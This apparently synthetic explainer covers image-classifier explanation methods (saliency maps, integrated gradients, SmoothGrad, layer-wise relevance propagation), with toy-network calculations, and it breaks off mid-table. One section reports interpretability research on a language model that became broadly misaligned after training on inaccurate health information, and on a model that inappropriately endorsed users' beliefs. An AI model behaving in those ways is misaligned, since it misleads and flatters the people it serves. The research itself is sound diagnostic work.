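# Saliency maps, relevance propagation and class activation maps, and whether such explanations are an extra output of the model

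## Classifiers, heatmaps and the terms needed to discuss them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a class, such as "horse" or "car". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical settings from labelled examples, and nobody can read off from those settings why one particular photograph received one particular name. Saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation and class activation maps are attempts to fill this gap. Each method takes a trained classifier and a single image and computes a heatmap, a picture that fits over the image and whose colours mark how much each part mattered to the result. (In research on human vision, "saliency map" has a separate meaning, a map of where people's eyes go first.)

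In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older kind of model that works from statistical summaries of small image patches. Both recognised horses with high accuracy, but on certain horse photographs their heatmaps had almost nothing in common. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's map highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older model's decision for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car"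 to "horse".

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, state the question behind a heatmap as "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" A heatmap addresses only a narrow part of that question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a user who asks which features mattered and by how much, and a method that returns one number per feature. That list of numbers is an attribution. For an image, the features are the pixels, and a heatmap is the attribution drawn as a picture.

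Each heatmap is specific to an image and a class, and the class need not be the one the classifier chose. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog, for which the "tiger cat" map covers the cat and the "boxer" map covers the dog. Even with the class fixed, a map could answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a husky as an example. "Why husky?" is a different question from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and fur texture may settle the second but have no bearing on why the animal is a dog at all. The paper finds no consensus on which of these questions saliency maps should answer.

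### From pixels to a class score

Most of the methods use the classifier's internal steps. The first convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The results for each filter form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer does the same to these feature maps.

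*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network typical of its period. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, starts with 96 filters and ends its convolutional part with 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 values each. In higher layers, the maps are coarser but respond to more specific features. The second layer responds to corners and edges, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole keyboards and dogs.

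Networks commonly turn their last feature maps into a classification in one of two ways. Zeiler and Fergus's network puts all 9,216 values into one list and passes it through fully connected layers, in which every value influences every unit. Other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, so a map holding the values 4, 0, 2 and 2 becomes 2. They then compute a weighted sum of these means for each class. Class activation maps depend on this second design.

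The network produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose three classes have scores of 6, 4 and 1. The first class then gets a probability of about 88%. If the second score drops from 4 to 2, the first class rises to about 98%, although its own score has not changed. Because a search for a high probability can succeed merely by lowering the other classes' scores, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their saliency maps also use the score, as does Grad-CAM. Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities instead, and this difference alone can make two maps of the same image differ.

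The forward pass is the computation from pixels to class scores. A backward pass starts at one class score and goes back through the layers to the pixels, assigning a number to every unit. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights. An explanation method does not change the weights, but keeps the numbers assigned to the pixels or to an intermediate layer.

### Explaining a finished model

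Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, meaning that someone computes them for an already trained model without changing its predictions. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach passive and the second active. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes the second kind of model as one that takes inputs such as age or heart rate and connects them to the output by a short calculation. In a deep image network, a pixel means little by itself and the calculation is enormous. Gilpin and colleagues put ResNet, a standard network, at about 50 million learned parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single image.

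Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it doesn't require giving up accuracy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes it as taking any model, typically the best performer, and analysing it in a second step. But the explanation is a separate calculation, so someone has to check whether it is true of the model.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, which is much easier to check. The source tag was an implausible explanation for "horse", but the cutting and pasting showed that it was faithful. Faithfulness is usually harder to establish. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning* has a photograph of a dog behind a copy of the book, which a network labels "greyhound" with a probability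 of 35%. Two methods highlight the dog and some patches around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. Grad-CAM's map looks absurd, but the network may have used the book, and there is no known correct explanation to compare the map with. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) warn in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that judging by eye favours methods whose maps match people's expectations, possibly at the expense of methods that reflect the network better.

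### Sensitivity, contribution and occlusion

"How much a pixel mattered" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from confusing them. Ancona and colleagues illustrate two of these meanings with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the model predicts $115,000. Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. One more dollar in the first investment adds $1.05 to the prediction and one more in the second adds $10, so by this measure the second matters about ten times as much. Contribution is the share of the output credited to each input. The first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, so by this measure the first matters more.

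Both answers are useful, sensitivities for deciding where to put a spare dollar and contributions for explaining where the $115,000 comes from. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, while contribution shows what makes it a car. In the simple case, according to Samek and colleagues, a feature contributes a lot only if it differs from some reference value and the output is sensitive to it. A pixel at the reference value therefore contributes nothing, even if the score is highly sensitive to it.

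Contributions can also be positive or negative. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive value as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it. The values are meant to add up to the score.

The third and most concrete meaning comes from occlusion, which removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square across photographs. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". For the money model, occlusion gives $105,000 and $10,000, which are exactly the contributions. Occlusion results and contributions match in linear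 models when zero is the reference, but they generally differ in a neural network.

Occlusion is easy to understand because every value is a measured change in the output. However, Ancona and colleagues found that the map depended on the size of the covering square, and centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds that a large mask can remove several features at once, that a small one can give noisy estimates, and that blocks of solid colour make a tissue sample look unlike any real tissue.

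Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 extra forward passes. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) puts the time for such a procedure at up to several hours per image, while methods that work back through the network's layers need only a single backward sweep. This speed explains much of the appeal of backward methods, but their numbers do not correspond directly to an observed change in the score.

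### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy network makes these differences visible. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can stand for the brightness of two pixels. Two hidden units process them:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), which responds when the first pixel is brighter than the second
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), which responds to their total brightness

The class score is s = 3·h1 + h2. For the input x = (2, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 3, so the score is 3·1 + 3 = 6. The table shows what happens when one or both inputs are set to zero.

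| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Score s | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | 1 | 3 | 6 | – |
| (0, 1), x1 removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 0), x2 removed | 2 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| (0, 0), both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The occlusion value of x1 is therefore 5, and that of x2 is −2. Removing pixel x2 raises the score by 2, because h2 falls by 1 but h1, which has a weight of 3, rises by 1.

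The two values add up to 3, although removing both pixels lowers the score by the full 6. The gap comes from the ReLU, which sets h1 to zero when x1 is removed and x1 − x2 equals −1. Without the ReLU, removing x1 would have lowered the score by 8, and the two values would add up to 8 − 2 = 6. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for occlusion and four gradient-based methods. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods can give values whose sums match the effect of removing each possible group of features, because one number per feature can't record how features act together.

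Using zero to mean "absent" is also a choice. If "absent" instead means a brightness of 1, a mid-grey rather than black, then taking x1 from 2 to 1 lowers the score to 2, so the value assigned to the first pixel becomes 4. The second pixel is already at 1, so its value becomes 0, and the evidence against the class disappears from the map. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method needs such a reference point, whether stated or not, and that nobody can interpret the numbers without knowing it.

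### Four methods, 2013 to 2017

The methods appeared within a few years of one another. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their saliency map in 2013, computing the sensitivity of the class score to every pixel in a single backward pass. In July 2015 Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backward through the layers. That December, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation maps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, published in 2016. These maps combine the last feature maps of a network that ends in global average pooling. Many networks do not end that way and had to be altered and retrained first. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues released in 2016 and published in 2017, uses gradients to avoid the retraining. Researchers still use such backward methods, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention*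 covers convolutional networks and newer designs such as vision transformers.

A user of any of these methods receives a class and a map. Whether the map is a second output of the model, and what that would show about the model, are separate questions from how good the map looks.

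## Gradients as a measure of sensitivity

The gradient of a class score contains one derivative for each pixel value, which measures how sensitive the score is to that value. Many later methods smooth the gradient, average it or change how it passes backward through the network.

### Simonyan's saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to one particular image I₀, a linear function approximates its score:

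S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

A small enough piece of a curve looks straight, and w is the slope of that piece. This slope holds only for I₀ and images very close to it, so w has to be calculated separately for each photograph.

A single backward pass gives all the derivatives. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so it has three derivatives. The saliency map keeps the largest absolute value of the three, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7. Each map that Simonyan and colleagues published is the average of ten maps, computed from different cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

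Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a reason for doing so in *SmoothGrad*. A classifier should recognise a ball whether it is dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, but brightening the ball would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative. They also found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the largest values are capped, for example at the 99th percentile, the picture may come out almost entirely black.

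Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, so in 2013 they used the sensitivity map to locate objects with a network trained without location labels. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the map and the background's colours from the bottom 30%. A standard segmentation program then divided the image by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. In that year's ImageNet localisation contest, which allowed five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%. The winner, trained with location labels, had an error of 29.9%. The group's own 2012 entry, which also used location labels, had an error of 50.0%.

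These numbers are old and have no bearing on today's object detectors. They did show that the gradient carries information about where an object is. But the colour segmentation also helped locate the object, and a box in the right place doesn't prove that the network relied on the pixels inside it.

### From sensitivity to contribution

In the toy network, both hidden units are active at the input (2, 1), so the ReLUs change nothing. The score is 3(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 4·x1 − 2·x2. The gradient is (4, −2), and Simonyan's map would show 4 and 2.

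Gradient times input turns sensitivities into contributions by multiplying each derivative by its input value. Here it gives (8, −2), which adds up to the score of 6. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Occlusion, which measures that change directly, gave 5 and −2.

The two methods agree on x2 because the slope stays at −2 as x2 falls from 1 to 0. They disagree on x1 because the slope changes as x1 falls from 2 to 0. From 2 to 1 the slope is 4, so the score drops from 6 to 2. At x1 = 1 the two pixels are equally bright and h1 switches off. Only h2 responds below that point, so the slope is 1 and the score drops by 1 more, for a total drop of 5. Gradient times input multiplies the initial slope of 4 by the full distance of 2, which gives 8.

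If black has the value 0, multiplying by the input also gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, so a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues add that the product looks sharper than the plain gradient partly because the photograph is sharp. An edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

### Noisy maps

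Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. The toy network shows how this can happen. At (1.01, 1), h1 is barely active and the gradient is (4, −2). At (0.99, 1), h1 is off and the gradient is (1, 1). The score changes only from 2.04 to 1.99, but the second pixel's derivative changes sign. A real network has a huge number of such switching points.

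Smilkov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real classifier. They moved in tiny steps from one photograph to a second that a person could not tell apart from it, and recorded the derivatives of a single pixel. The network classified every image on the way correctly, while the derivatives fluctuated strongly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

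SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the n gradient maps at x + noise

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. At (1.01, 1) in the toy network, small noise leaves h1 active in about half of the copies, so the average gradient is roughly (2.5, −0.5).

In a random sample of 200 images, the team judged by eye that the smoothed maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They acknowledge that the speckle might be a true description of how the network decides. Sarpong and Commey show that the averaged gradient is the gradient of a different model, whose output is averaged over noisy copies of the input. In the toy example, the average is (2.5, −0.5), but no single input has that gradient. SmoothGrad therefore describes the network's behaviour around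 an image better than a plain gradient does, but it no longer describes the network's exact response at that image.

Changing the training is another way to get cleaner maps. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause errors. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for very wide two-layer networks and very small changes, this acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute input gradients. Such a penalty favours maps with a few strong pixels, and the paper's experiments show the same tendency. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that the sharper maps are sometimes brittle, and that smoothing the feature maps during adversarial training makes them more coherent. Some of the speckle therefore comes from the network rather than from the saliency method. But adversarial training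 produces a different classifier, so it is not a post-hoc remedy.

A gradient can describe a network exactly and still be a poor guide to what the network predicts, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs and leaves the slopes largely unconstrained. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions, and compared its sensitivities and contributions with reference values derived from the equations. The forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but the network's sensitivities and contributions could be furthest from the reference values where its forecasts were best.

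### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over small amounts of noise does little for a second weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though raising x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

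Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise artificial DNA sequences that contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, so they knew which letters ought to matter. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also uses a reference input, which they call the baseline. It changes the baseline x′ gradually into the actual input x, averages the gradient along this straight path, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

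IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturated network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, so a map takes that many backward passes instead of one.

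Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms, properties that they think any attribution should have. They chose this route because poor results in an experiment could come from the model, the attribution method or the unnatural images that the test creates, and they found no experiment that could separate these causes. Two of the axioms matter most here:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline.
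- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and get different scores, that feature must have a non-zero attribution.

The name "sensitivity" is confusing for this axiom because the word normally means a plain derivative, which violates the axiom, as the saturated network shows. Completeness implies the sensitivity axiom, since if only one feature changes, its attribution must equal the whole difference in output. Bau explains that completeness follows from calculus, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires attributions to be identical for networks that give identical outputs for every input.

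With a baseline of (0, 0), the path to (2, 1) in the toy network runs through (1, 0.5) and other points where the first pixel is twice as bright as the second. Both hidden units are active at all these points, so the gradient is (4, −2) throughout. Integrated gradients therefore gives (8, −2), the same as gradient times input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that the two methods agree in any network where scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. ReLU networks have this property if they contain no biases, the constants that most networks add at each layer. The saturated network has biases, and the two methods give different results for it. Hesse and colleagues also removed the biases from standard networks, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy, which let them compute integrated gradients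 with one backward pass.

Many different attributions can still satisfy completeness. Suppose both pixels start at zero and return to their actual values one after the other. If x1 returns first, it raises the score from 0 to 8, and x2 then lowers it by 2, to 6. If x2 returns first, it adds 1, and x1 then adds 5. Averaging each pixel's contribution over both orders gives the Shapley values (6.5, −0.5), which also add up to 6.

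| Method, for the input (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | −2 | – |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Occlusion with zero | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 6.5 | −0.5 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own result to the Shapley value seems somewhat subjective, but they argue that the Shapley value takes a lot of computation for images and relies on mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data. They also presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom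 and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

Even a method that satisfies the axioms can miss an important effect. For the input (1, 2), the toy network's h1 is off, the score is 3, and integrated gradients gives (1, 2), so the second pixel appears to support the class. But setting that pixel to zero switches h1 on and raises the score to 4. The second pixel's brightness was keeping h1 off, and integrated gradients misses this because the effect isn't visible at any point on the path from (0, 0).

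The baseline must be chosen as carefully as the method. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image, after checking that its score is close to zero. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the resulting map would reflect the microscope too. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that a black baseline can be so unlike real images that it produces artefacts, and that a single path can accumulate noise from unstable gradients. It proposes sampling along the path instead of relying on one fixed baseline.

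Despite these difficulties, the method has exposed real faults in networks. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

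### Changing the rule at each ReLU

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also send a signal backward from a chosen unit to the pixels, but they change what happens at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to show which pattern in an image activates a particular feature map. The method runs the network's operations in reverse and applies a ReLU to the backward signal at each layer. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this treatment of the ReLU, deconvolution is equivalent to computing a gradient.

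The true derivative passes a signal through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, whatever the sign of the signal. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass at this step and lets through only positive signals. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, requires both to be positive. Four units are enough to show the effect:

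| Forward input | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result of guided backpropagation is no longer a derivative. Suppose the toy network has a second class with the score t = 4·h1 − h2. At (2, 1) the gradient of t is (3, −5), so raising x1 by 0.1 raises t by 0.3. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at h2 and returns (4, −4), which is wrong for both pixels.

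Springenberg and colleagues wanted clear pictures of what the higher layers respond to, and the change worked for that purpose. Their network had no max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small area. Deconvolution normally relies on the recorded positions of those values, so it failed on this network, but guided backpropagation still produced sharp images.

Sharpness is a weaker reason to prefer a map when the aim is to explain a class score. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in the same photograph, and guided backpropagation seemed the worst at telling the two classes apart. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that this happens because both altered rules essentially recover parts of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. A recovered image looks convincing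 to a person, so these maps can be highly plausible even when there is little reason to think they are faithful.

### Gradient attribution inside language models

The same arithmetic works on a network's internal activations, and researchers now use it to study language models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a case from OpenAI. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations in terms of many features, or latents, only a few of which are active at a time. The team typically uses one with 2 million latents. Testing each by removal would take a separate forward pass, so they estimate the effects with a gradient:

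attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the model's activation, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to a given answer. The formula is again gradient times input, with the average activation as the baseline. A high value means that removing the latent should make the answer less likely.

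The team applied this to a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and selected the 100 latents whose attributions differed most between the two kinds of answer. To check the estimates, they strengthened or suppressed each latent while the model was writing, and another model graded the answers. They also tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one, and fewer of those changed the behaviour.

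Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately, and the same latent ranked first. It is associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, the largest effects of any latent tested. They distinguish this procedure from taking a plain gradient, which finds latents that could produce an answer whether or not they were active. They also warn that the estimate is poor on a plateau, which is the saturation problem again.

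Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far such estimates differ from the effects of actually replacing a component's activation. They traced most of the error to non-linear steps later in the network, and corrections based only on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. Their own correction uses the second derivative of the output, which measures how fast the slope changes. It needs one additional backward pass, and a version that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on a model with 8 billion parameters. At that size, integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The correction relies on the smooth activation functions common in language models. A ReLU's slope changes only at the switching point, so in the toy network the second derivative at (2, 1) is zero, and the correction would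 leave the estimate for x1 at 8.

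## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the class score itself among the pixels, whereas gradient methods begin with the score's slope. LRP first divides the score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and continues down to the pixels. These shares are called relevance. Bach and colleagues designed the method for classifiers in which a score above zero means that an object is present and a score below zero means that it is absent. Zero is the point of greatest uncertainty, and the pixels' shares account for the score's distance from it.

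### Conservation from layer to layer

Relevance travels down in messages, one along each connection. The messages that a unit sends must add up to the relevance it holds, which is the sum of the messages it receives from above. The total therefore stays the same in every layer:

score = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

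Conservation alone does not determine the map. For the linear classifier 4·x1 − 2·x2 and the input (2, 1), the terms are 8 and −2, so the score is 6. Dividing the score in proportion to the terms' absolute values gives x1 a share of 4.8 and x2 a share of 1.2. These shares add up to 6, but x2's positive share makes it appear to support the class even though it lowers the score. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that a decomposition can conserve the score without being meaningful. They define LRP as a set of constraints, which many formulas satisfy.

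### The basic rule and the gradient

A unit i with activation aᵢ contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ to a unit j in the next layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. All these contributions, plus the bias if there is one, add up to zⱼ. The basic rule divides the relevance of unit j in the same proportions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the toy network at (2, 1), h1 and h2 each contribute 3 to the score of 6, so each has a relevance of 3. The pixels contribute 2 and −1 to h1, which add up to 1, so x1 receives 2/1 × 3 = 6 and x2 receives −1/1 × 3 = −3. The pixels contribute 2 and 1 to h2, which add up to 3, so x1 receives 2/3 × 3 = 2 and x2 receives 1/3 × 3 = 1.

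| | From h1 | From h2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| x2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Gradient times input also gives (8, −2), and the two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases. To see why, write each unit's relevance as its activation times some factor, Rⱼ = aⱼ·cⱼ. A ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged, so zⱼ equals aⱼ for every active unit, and Rⱼ/zⱼ is simply cⱼ. An inactive unit has no activation and no relevance. The basic rule then becomes

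cᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ·cⱼ, summed over the active units j

A backward pass computes the gradient with this formula. The factor for a pixel is therefore the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, and the pixel's relevance is this derivative times its value. In the toy network the factors are 3 for h1 and 1 for h2, which gives 3 + 1 = 4 for x1 and −3 + 1 = −2 for x2. If the network has biases, the rule still gives gradient times input, but the biases absorb some of the relevance, so the pixels' shares no longer add up to the score.

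### The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions almost cancel. At (1.01, 1), h1 receives 1.01 and −1, so its activation is 0.01 and its relevance is 0.03. Dividing by 0.01 turns this tiny relevance into messages of 3.03 and −3. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to about 0.28 and −0.27. But ε also absorbs relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

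The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators by handling positive and negative contributions separately. In the form that Montavon and colleagues use, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) The two parameters set how strongly negative contributions count. With a common choice, α = 2 and β = 1, relevance is conserved only if a unit has inputs of both signs. The toy network's h2 has only positive inputs, so it would pass down twice the relevance it holds unless the program treated it as a special case.

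With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. All of h1's relevance goes to x1, its only positive input, while h2 still gives 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. The result is (5, 1), which adds up to 6, as the basic rule's (8, −2) does, but x2 now counts for the class instead of against it. Occlusion, like the basic rule, gives x2 a negative value. When the score is positive, no pixel can get a negative value with α = 1 and β = 0, so we can't learn anything about the network from the lack of negative evidence in such a map.

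Samek and colleagues describe a compromise, the gamma rule, which multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ and then distributes the relevance as the basic rule does. When γ = 0, this is the basic rule, and as γ grows, it approaches the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. At γ = 1, the toy network's second pixel gets exactly zero relevance.

| Rule, for the input (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | −2 | 6 |
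| Epsilon, with ε = 1 between pixels and hidden units | 4.5 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

### Different rules for different layers

Practitioners usually combine these rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers of tissue samples, uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and the basic or epsilon rule elsewhere. The basic rule follows the gradient, so its maps become noisy after passing through many ReLUs. Favouring positive contributions smooths the maps and requires only one backward pass. But near the output, negative weights help separate the classes, so a rule that keeps both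 signs is more useful there.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) acknowledges that users typically choose the parameters α and ε to get heatmaps of the desired quality. It finds that α = 2 and β = 1 work well for CaffeNet, a standard image network, but produce overly sparse maps for GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance for handwritten digits. If users adjust the rules until a map looks right, its plausibility is no longer evidence that it is faithful to the model.

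LRP is fast with any choice of propagation rules. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues on VGG-16, a widely used image network, it produced about 204 maps per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients with 25 evaluations per map and 2.4 for occlusion with patches.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules from a general principle. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus the slope times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the nearby point, which is then called a root, the slope terms account for the whole value:

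f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the root) · (xᵢ − rootᵢ)

Good roots for an entire deep network are hard to find, and the nearest root may look identical to the original image. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that the method treats a unit's relevance as its activation times a positive constant, and that the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 follows for ReLU networks. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the basic rule follows from placing the root at zero.

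The toy network shows how much the result depends on the choice of root. The relevance of h1 is 3·(x1 − x2), so its slopes are 3 for x1 and −3 for x2, and it is zero wherever the two pixels are equally bright.

| Root for h1 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
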